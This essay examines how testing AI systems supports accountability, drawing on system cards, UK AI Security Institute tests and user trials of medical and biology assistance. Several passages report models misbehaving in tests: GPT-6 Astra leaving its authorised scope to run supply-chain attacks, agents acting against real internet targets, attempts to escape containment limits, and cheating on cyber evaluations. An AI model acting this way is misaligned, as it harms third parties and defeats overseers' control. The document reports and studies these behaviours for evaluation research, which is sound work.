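# Accountability through evaluation: how testing AI systems is meant to support responsible deployment

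## What evaluation, assurance and accountability mean

AI evaluation is the practice of measuring what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects people, and judging the result against a standard. Companies that train AI models test them during development and before release, and commonly publish the results in a report called a system card. Government institutes, universities and specialist firms also run tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. It also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied their deployment decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, named in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold a model back.

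Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that systematically testing a system for possible risks makes it less opaque. Testing also helps to predict downstream harm (harm that reaches people once the system is in use), quantifies how likely that harm is, and can reveal the mechanisms behind it. People need this understanding to decide responsibly whether to develop or release a system. The researchers therefore call evaluation "a foundation for meaningful accountability".

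Calling evaluation a "foundation" for accountability could mean that it is one of several things accountability needs, or that it is most of what accountability consists of. Distinguishing these readings requires some definitions, which are easier to follow with a hypothetical example of a company that releases a chatbot to answer medical questions from the public.

### Evaluation

In a directed test, as Weidinger and colleagues describe it, testers pick a target, turn it into something they can observe, measure it, and judge the result. For the chatbot, the target might be the risk that a user takes a dangerous dose of medicine. Testers can't observe that risk directly before release, so they might have the chatbot answer 1,000 written questions about dosage and measure the share of answers in which a panel of doctors finds a dangerous error. If that share is 2%, someone still has to decide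 whether it is safe enough. It might be tolerable in a tool that drafts notes for a pharmacist who checks every line, but not in an app that a parent consults alone. Evaluation can also be exploratory. Testers may probe the chatbot or watch how patients use it, and so find risks that nobody had thought to write questions about.

Three kinds of test are common. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best, for example whether a chatbot can identify which common drugs are lethal together. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do, such as whether the chatbot corrects a user who has misdiagnosed herself or goes along with her. A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model work, such as a filter that blocks requests for a lethal dose. Testers often check these protections by red teaming, in which people or programs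 try to make the system fail.

A good result on one kind of test does not guarantee a good result on the others. A chatbot with excellent medical knowledge may still flatter a patient by agreeing with a mistaken theory, and a cautious chatbot may have a filter that fails when the user claims to be writing a novel. Weidinger and colleagues also want tests of how people interact with a system and of its effects on society, since whether a capability does any harm depends on context.

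Who runs the test also matters. Weidinger and colleagues give the developer the primary responsibility for testing because it knows the system best, but the developer also has a product to sell. It can hire an outside firm, which brings a new perspective but usually works on terms that the developer helped to write. An independent outsider, such as a university hospital that tests the chatbot on its own initiative, has no obligations to the developer but may have only the access that the public has. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that a company's statements can draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but lack the access they need to assess risk.

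### Assurance, audit and false assurance

Most people who rely on the chatbot will never test it. A patient who asks it about drug interactions cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Economists call such products credence goods. Dave and colleagues apply the term to AI, where customers use test scores as a stand-in for capabilities they cannot assess directly. The patient needs assurance, which is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, for someone who cannot check. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, also treats assurance as something for people other than the developer, but has used the word for the evidence rather than the confidence it produces. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) equates assurance with giving "reliable evidence to external stakeholders" that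 AI systems are, among other things, legal, effective and safe.

Assurance requires an argument, not only the measurement that an evaluation produces. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) traces this idea to the assurance cases of safety-critical engineering, which treat safety as a claim to justify with structured evidence rather than a property to measure. A safety case for the chatbot would state the claim (that it is safe enough for healthy adults asking about over-the-counter medicines), give reasons for believing it, and support each reason with evidence. The 2% figure would be one piece of evidence, but the case would also need evidence that the 1,000 written questions resemble what patients actually type.

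An audit is one way to produce assurance. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor might rerun the dosage test, but would also check whether the company tested the version it released and who approved the result. Usage has not settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "assurance" for work that is proactive and perhaps voluntary, and links "audit" with looking back and punishing. The terms differ partly in tone, since both cover an organisation's processes as well as its product.

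False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that goes beyond the evidence, and it can arise even when the test is sound. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test setting but are read as evidence of broader safety. The phrase is a little misleading, because nobody need intend to deceive. For example, an advertisement calls the chatbot "clinically tested" on the basis of the company's 2% result on English-language questions, and a patient with kidney disease assumes that the testing covered people like her. The chatbot may be safe for her, but she has no good reason to think so.

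Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. They also borrow a term from the study of auditing, the "expectations gap", for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job that auditors do.

### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, called accountability "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against", and thought this had made it nearly useless for analysis. He wanted a way to establish whether European Union institutions answered to anyone. He traced the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to provide a count of what they owned. Citizens now demand an account from those in authority.

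He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or, more loosely, the press and the public.

For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing out information. Some scholars would drop this element and count reporting, justifying and debating as enough. Bovens counts fines and criminal penalties as consequences, but also a ruined reputation or an uncomfortable appearance before television cameras. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing agency and leave the punishment to parliament. Transparency alone does not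 amount to accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the definition also works for a company. A private developer, however, has a duty to explain itself only where a law, a contract or its own promise creates one. Suppose the chatbot's developer publishes the 2% figure in a system card. This informs readers but doesn't yet justify releasing the chatbot at that error rate. If the developer published by choice, it could also have published nothing, or something more flattering. Readers may object on social media, but the company can ignore them.

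A health regulator, by contrast, might have the power to demand the transcripts of the dangerous answers, ask why the testers left out questions about children, conclude that 2% is too high and order the chatbot off the market. The test and its result are the same in both cases. A test result gives the actor material for an explanation and the forum something to question. The obligation to explain, the questioning, the judgement and the consequences have to come from elsewhere.

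This supports the modest reading of "foundation". NTIA's later *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published in 2024 under the previous US administration, similarly presents accountability as a chain in which disclosures and access support independent evaluations, which in turn feed into liability and regulation.

### The chain from test to consequence

Spelled out in full, the argument for accountability through evaluation needs five links.

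1. Someone tests the system. This link breaks if the test measures something other than the risk in its title. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test of harmful stereotypes that scored associations between pairs of words, among them "Norwegian" and "salmon", which insults nobody.

2. The tester or the developer publishes the result. This breaks if they leave out bad findings or the conditions of the test. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely lets an outsider tell whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

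3. Readers infer from the result how much harm the system will do in use. This breaks if the product behaves differently from the system in the test. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that access to web search changes a model's output, so a chatbot that passed its dosage test without search may answer patients differently once it has it.

4. The developer decides on release in the light of that inference. This breaks if the launch date is already fixed and the safety team is under pressure to sign off.

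5. A forum imposes consequences if the developer decided badly. This breaks if no forum has the power to do so, or if none can work out whom to blame. Bovens calls the latter the problem of many hands. One company trained the model, another built the medical app, a clinic recommended it, and each can point to the others.

The strongest technical doubts concern the inference about harm. Google DeepMind once argued in a safety case that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case in which the reviewers challenge that argument. They argue that the tests observed behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked an internal capability. They also argue that for decisions with very high stakes,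 behavioural tests are not enough on their own if nobody can inspect the system's workings. The objection is weaker for the medical chatbot because a dosage error is easier to observe than a hidden capability, but it still applies because 1,000 questions are only a sample.

Test results sometimes change what a company releases, even when nobody has penalized it. Brundage and colleagues cite two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose testing found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

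The last link also affects the earlier ones. Bovens observes that actors who expect a forum to judge them badly adjust beforehand. A developer that expects a regulator to read its dosage test has a reason to design a better one, though it may equally have a reason not to examine children's doses closely.

### The conditions that Weidinger and colleagues set

Weidinger and colleagues never claimed that testing produces accountability unaided. For evaluation to have an impact, they wrote, four conditions must hold:

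- Tests must exist for the relevant risks. In their own survey, which ran to October 2023, they found few tests for several kinds of harm and none that anyone had applied to AI-generated video.
- Developers and others must run the tests regularly. Early tests can still shape a system but tell less about it, while late tests tell more when there is less left to change, so a single round at either end will not do.
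- The tests must have real consequences.
- Testing must become more standardised and more independent. Part of the reason is that developers who know a test will tune their systems to it, after which a good score means less.

The condition about consequences is weaker than it sounds when compared with Bovens's definition. Weidinger and colleagues explain it mostly as a matter of good organisation. Results must reach decision-makers in time to influence their decisions, and the testing teams must be properly staffed and separate from the people who build the system. They allow that the decision-makers may be outside the company, and elsewhere they ask for swift recourse for people who suffer harm. But in the condition itself they name no outsider with the power to question a developer and impose consequences on it, so a company could come close to meeting the condition while answering only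 to itself.

All thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of systems they propose to test. A developer gains if the public accepts testing as grounds for trust, so their argument calls for some care and their concessions are more telling. They call evaluation incomplete because no set of tests covers every risk, failures that nobody anticipates go untested, and some harms are too slow or diffuse to measure. Many researchers agree that the evidence needs scrutiny. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers from AI ethics and AI safety, two communities that often disagree, and found the theme that safety claims must be justified before they count as evidence in about three quarters of the papers on each side.

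They also say that evaluation is never value-neutral. Somebody chooses which harms to test for, whose experience counts in measuring them, and what score is good enough. Weidinger and colleagues argue that such thresholds are legitimate only if they come from adequate institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or deliberation that includes the people affected. If the chatbot's developer alone decides that a 2% rate of dangerous answers is acceptable, patients have had no say in that decision, even if the rate was measured accurately.

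## What test results reveal about an opaque system

Weidinger and colleagues claimed, first, that testing makes an AI system less opaque. A system can be opaque in two ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Nobody can work out what a language model will do by looking at its parts. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the training process adjusts until the output improves. No programmer writes the rule by which a chatbot answers a question about drug doses. Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, can pick out some patterns in the weights, but they can't yet use them to predict how a model will behave in a new situation. Even the developer, who can inspect every weight, has to run the model to find out what it does.

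AI systems are also opaque because of ordinary corporate secrecy. Developers know much that outsiders don't, such as what data they used, how the model did in unpublished tests and what went wrong when their own staff used it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, got some of this information when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering, and a version of the model described as "railfree". In return, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

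Testing makes a model less opaque to its developer, but outsiders learn nothing from the results unless the developer publishes them. If the developer has tested very little, publishing everything mostly shows how little it knows about the model.

### What one test added

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that it had examined before public release. AISI gave the model a security exercise with a limited scope in a simulated environment. It counted the runs in which the model left that scope and, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

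These figures are limited because the tests took place entirely in simulation and AISI ran Astra with its cyber classifiers off. OpenAI uses these filters to block such activity, so 29.2% describes the model without some of the protections in place when customers use it.

Even so, the test produced knowledge that nobody could have got from the weights. It measured how often the behaviour occurred and showed it becoming more common across three models. It also partly explained the behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, so a tester who counted only requests for permission would have scored Astra as the most careful of the three.

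AISI then reworded the instructions to explicitly confine the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions can't explain all of the behaviour.

OpenAI's own tests appear to show the opposite. Its safety overview for Astra reports that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The system card describes Astra as stronger at staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation built on tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that Astra received 34 serious flags across the simulation's 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol.

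OpenAI found Astra better behaved than its predecessor, while AISI found it more than four times as likely to attack something it was not supposed to attack. Both can be right, because OpenAI measured how often things go wrong across a large body of coding work, and AISI measured what happens in a security exercise where attacking outsiders is one way to get ahead. An average over ordinary tasks can improve while conduct in one kind of situation gets worse. OpenAI's simulation contains a small example of this. Socket notes that Astra drew fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. Anyone who had read only one of the two sets of results would have formed a confident but incomplete view of Astra.

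AISI ran an earlier cyber test 122 times across several models. It found that in 10 of those runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Testers can use past incidents to decide where to look, and AISI considers them valuable. It adds that a full assessment would also have to catch failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an open technical question.

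### Reading a system card

Most people who want to know how a model did in its tests have to rely on the developer's system card. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day it released the model. Anthropic's release post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), lists METR and the firm Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) had access through Anthropic's API over 10 business days and gave the model five tasks. The claims below come from the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

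| Claim | Evidence behind it | Who produced it | Hard for a reader to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has abilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones | Results only modestly different from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses | Anthropic | Whether more effort by testers would have overcome the weaknesses |
| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and has not brought a sustained doubling in the pace of development | Internal measures of pace, plus outside testing | Anthropic, with METR | The internal measures |
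| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | The argument in a separate Risk Report of August 2026 | Anthropic | Whether that argument holds for this model |
| There is no indication that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | An internal set of cyber tests | Anthropic | Whether better-resourced attackers would get more out of it |
| As an agent, it resists hidden malicious instructions at least as well as Opus 5, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested | Tests without the extra safeguards used in the released product | Anthropic | How far those safeguards make up the difference |

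Anthropic produced nearly all of this evidence. METR's contribution concerns only the second row, and METR is careful not to overstate it. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. It did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims and conduct match what its developer intends.

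In the card, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That is a fair description, but "consistent with" is weaker than "confirmed". The release post is easier to misread, because it mentions Anthropic's outside evaluators and, in the next sentence, reports that Opus 5.5 is the strongest model Anthropic has tested on its automated behavioural audit. The audit is Anthropic's own, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (Franzen, 2026) gives its size as roughly 2,000 scenarios. A hurried reader could easily credit METR with a finding about alignment that METR expressly declined to make.

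The claims about weapons and misalignment also rest on documents or judgements from earlier models, so checking them means examining those older arguments, which may themselves be weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined one such document and drew on non-public material from Anthropic, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. The review covered the February 2026 report and a different risk, so it doesn't count directly against the August report that the Opus 5.5 card relies on. It is still a reason not to treat a reference to a risk report as sufficient evidence.

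In the card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and slightly worse on single requests about illegal substances. Including these results makes the favourable claims somewhat more believable, because a company that wanted only an advertisement would have left them out. But readers still learn only about the failures that Anthropic looked for and decided to report.

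A relative improvement in a test result doesn't show how often a system still misbehaves. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a test of attempts to cross containment boundaries, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. That could be a fall from 20% of runs to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. A security team would need the actual rates to decide whether to let the model work unattended.

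### What a published result has to include

Two recent documents, both voluntary, try to standardise what testers disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. Its criteria cover the test's relevance to a real threat, how testers built and scored it, how hard they worked to draw out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what it was compared with, and how the developer interpreted the result. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidelines, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which cover choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Because the draft deals with automated benchmarks, it is less useful for judging a red-teaming exercise or a study of how patients use a medical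 chatbot.

To judge a test result, a reader needs at least the following:

- **Model version.** Developers often test early versions, or versions without filters. AISI's 29.2% would mean something quite different if OpenAI's classifiers had been on.
- **Elicitation effort.** This is the work testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. AISI has found that raising the cap on how much computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the field appears to be advancing. A low score under a tight cap may only reflect the cap.
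- **Sample size.** A rate of 29.2% could come from 7 runs in 24 or from 70 in 240. By a standard calculation (a 95% Wilson interval), the true rate would plausibly lie between 15% and 49% in the first case, and between 24% and 35% in the second.
- **Human baseline.** If the medical chatbot makes dangerous errors in 2% of answers, it matters a good deal whether pharmacists answering the same questions make them in 0.1% or 5%.
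- **Scoring rule.** AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a reader needs to know whether a cheated solution counts as a success. METR warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on choices of this kind about what to detect and how to treat it.
- **Threshold.** If the developer did not say beforehand which score would be too high, it can call almost any score acceptable afterwards.

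In a test published in December 2026, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted way in, and asked models to take control of part of it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

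AISI also listed its test's limitations. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, responding to the intrusion. It was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Because of a configuration error, the models started further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it noted that bigger budgets or human steering could improve the results. These details let readers see that the models showed real skill, but against a hardened network that nobody was defending at the time. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise said the result was no proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

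### How much developers disclose

Few developers disclose this much about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, from training data to effects on users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Some of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well even if its model were dangerous.

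Of the gaps in what companies disclose, the one about how AI systems are used and what effects they have matters most to the claim that testing supports accountability. To check whether a developer's tests predicted harm, people need to compare the results with what happened after release, which is among the things companies disclose least.

System cards can also come late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people could first use the model. Laws such as California's SB 53 have since required some reporting from the largest developers.

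### Seeing a system and governing it

Even if every developer met these standards, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, would doubt that the public could hold developers to account. Their 2018 paper, *Seeing without Knowing*, criticises the idea that looking inside an algorithmic system is enough to understand and govern it.

Ananny and Crawford argued that people can see a system's code or data and still not understand how it behaves, and that sometimes its own engineers can't explain it either. Systems also change, so a view from one moment goes out of date, and an organisation can disclose so much that the important facts get lost. Transparency also puts the burden on individuals to find information, interpret it and act on it. If those who see a problem have no power to change anything, disclosure may only make them cynical. Ananny and Crawford wanted scrutiny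 to cover the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines. If even people with a complete view cannot explain a system's failures, Ananny and Crawford suggested asking whether anyone should deploy it, or build it at all.

The point about knowledge is a weaker objection to testing than to disclosure of code or weights, because testers learn by making a system do things. AISI rewrote Astra's instructions and ran the model again, and this experiment taught it something about the causes of the behaviour without requiring it to understand the weights. Ananny and Crawford's worry still applies to those who read the results. Mathur quotes AISI's disclosure of the configuration error in full, yet in one sentence describes the Zero Energy network both as "weakly defended" and as having stronger security controls. If a technology editor who has AISI's explanation can describe the central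 condition of the test inconsistently, the general public will struggle to understand it too.

Defenders of publishing system cards can answer that the general public doesn't need to read them, because specialists can do so on its behalf. METR did this when it said publicly that Anthropic's risk report fell short of its conclusion. Ordinary readers could hardly have reached that judgement alone, and it would have been less useful to them if Anthropic had kept its argument private. This seems the best reply to Ananny and Crawford, because it leaves the interpretation to people equipped to do it rather than to individual members of the public.

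Testing gives outside bodies only limited power over developers. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic's conclusion but had no authority to make the company withdraw it or hold back a model. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by advising British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The advice may well protect them, but it is directed at potential victims and requires nothing of OpenAI.

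## Whether test results predict harm in use

Weidinger and colleagues also claimed that testing helps to predict the harm a system will do. AI developers seldom publish comparisons of their test results with what happened when people used the systems. Several groups of researchers have now made such comparisons and found that the common kinds of test were often poor predictors.

### How a score can mislead

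A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Testers usually measure a stand-in for the harm, and the stand-in may be a poor one. The stereotype test that counted "Norwegian" and "salmon" failed in this way. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives a starker example from tests of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. Caban, who works at the software company Red Hat, takes the example from a study of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven of which had flawed tasks.

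A test has external validity if its result carries over to other settings, such as a different group of users or the finished product.

A test can have either kind of validity without the other. A good exam on drug interactions may measure a chatbot's knowledge accurately but still be a poor guide to how patients will fare with it. The developer could instead measure how much thousands of patients like the chatbot's answers in the real app. That result would probably hold for next month's users too, but it measures satisfaction, and patients can be satisfied with dangerous advice.

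People who design psychological tests call how well scores predict a later outcome "predictive validity". They check it by comparing scores with that outcome, as a university might compare entrance marks with degree results. For AI, the outcome is what happens after release.

A benchmark can also leave out most of what its readers care about. Caban cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities listed under the EU AI Act. About 93% of the relevant coverage concerned how often models make things up and how reliably they perform. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Good scores on these public benchmarks are therefore no evidence either way about loss of control, and assessing that risk requires tests designed for the purpose.

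Caban proposes a rule of thumb for how flaws compound in tests of agents. Total validity is at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where V₁ is the share of the valid signal that survives task writing, V₂ the share that survives the use of simulated users, and V₃ the share that survives scoring. Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would leave at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

That number is only a rough guide. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, not a proved theorem, and could not estimate V₃ for any of the benchmark set-ups in the paper. The formula also counts every error as a loss, but two errors in a forecast can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The formula is still a useful warning against checking one stage of a test carefully and assuming the rest is sound.

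### Three layers of testing

Weidinger and colleagues sort tests into three layers by how much of the system's context they cover. Capability tests cover the system and its output, human interaction tests cover what happens to people who use it, and systemic impact tests cover its effects on society, the economy and the environment.

In the case of misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model states falsehoods, but not whether those falsehoods deceive anyone. That depends on who is using the model, for what purpose, and whether the product clearly labels its output as AI-generated, so testers need to study people using it. Whether the deception damages public knowledge depends on what people expect of shared information and on whether a society has fact-checkers and other institutions that people trust. A capability test alone could even rank two systems in the wrong order.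 A model that is wrong 1% of the time may mislead more people than one that is wrong 10% of the time, if users of the first have stopped checking its answers.

In their 2023 survey, Weidinger and colleagues found that most tests were at the capability layer, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. They thought developers were partly responsible, because most of the tests that companies published with new models were also at the capability layer.

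Caban cites a newer review of 84 academic and industry papers that found a similar imbalance: 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred evaluation and only 15% covered both. The categories differ from those of the 2023 survey, so the two counts cannot show whether the balance has shifted. Much of the imbalance is probably because a capability test needs a computer and a set of questions, whereas a study of human interaction needs volunteers, ethical approval and often months of work.

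### A medical chatbot with real people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere, measured how much can go wrong between the first layer and the second in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios that people might face at home, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

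The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each one to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group. They told the control group to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or a trusted website, most often the NHS site.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users on the course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

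The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because users had left something out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users then had trouble picking out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than among the models' suggestions.

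The models were partly at fault. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 questions from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenarios.

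The researchers then replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Across scenarios, their results were only weakly related to real people's results on choosing a course of action, and unrelated on naming conditions.

The simulation's failure matters because simulated users are the obvious way to make a human interaction test as cheap as an exam. Caban cites a similar problem in tests of retail customer service, where switching from one simulated user to another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, so a developer who relied on them would have less reliable results for some of the customers its product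 served worst.

The Oxford trial also has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to read about symptoms they didn't have, and a frightened patient might try harder. The trial used models from 2024, which developers have since replaced. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better in exams but don't know whether people using them will do better too. A chatbot that asked good follow-up questions, as a doctor does, might close much of the gap.

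The finding about the tests will probably hold for longer than the finding about the models, because exam questions contain all the information needed to answer them and patients' messages often do not. If professionals wrote the 1,000 dosage questions behind the hypothetical chatbot's 2% error rate, that rate covers only complete, well-organised questions, and not messages from patients who forget to mention a condition such as kidney disease.

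### Biology tests and work in a laboratory

The gap between a model and its users, which made the medical chatbots look more helpful than they were, can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Developers and governments worry that AI could help people with little training make biological weapons, and most tests of this risk check what a model knows. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a test at the human interaction layer could measure how hard it is for people to put such knowledge to malicious use.

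Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured something close to this. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

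The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) achieved with AI and 5 of 76 (6.6%) achieved without it. Yet Hong and colleagues report that frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, developing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Anyone using those benchmarks to predict what novices could do would have expected a large difference.

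In a companion study, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) forecast a higher completion rate with AI (27%) than without it (12%).

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can recognise a wrong answer, while a novice may not know what to ask next. In the trial, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. About 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

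The trial could not rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on cell culture (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and considerable help. The researchers warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

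Trials like this are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. This one ran from June to August 2025, and the researchers had to add GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out partway through. The results appeared in February 2026. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month has time to run a biology benchmark, but not an eight-week laboratory trial.

Together, the Oxford and laboratory trials rule out a simple correction to test results. If tests always exaggerated what people could do with a model, a regulator could treat the results as a cautious upper limit. That might be tolerable for dangerous abilities, where the error would lead to too much care, but the same exaggeration leads to too little care with a medical chatbot.

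### The model and the product

A test may also fail to predict harm because customers don't use the model on its own. ChatGPT combines its model with hidden instructions, moderation filters and a search tool. Testers usually reach the model through an API, the connection that software uses to send it requests, so their tests leave out much of what ChatGPT adds.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compares GPT-5.3 Instant's answers through the API with its answers through the ChatGPT website. The researchers used 401 questions from two benchmarks, one on social bias and one on safety. They tested both routes with web search on and off, and asked every question three times in each of the four conditions, which gave 4,812 answers.

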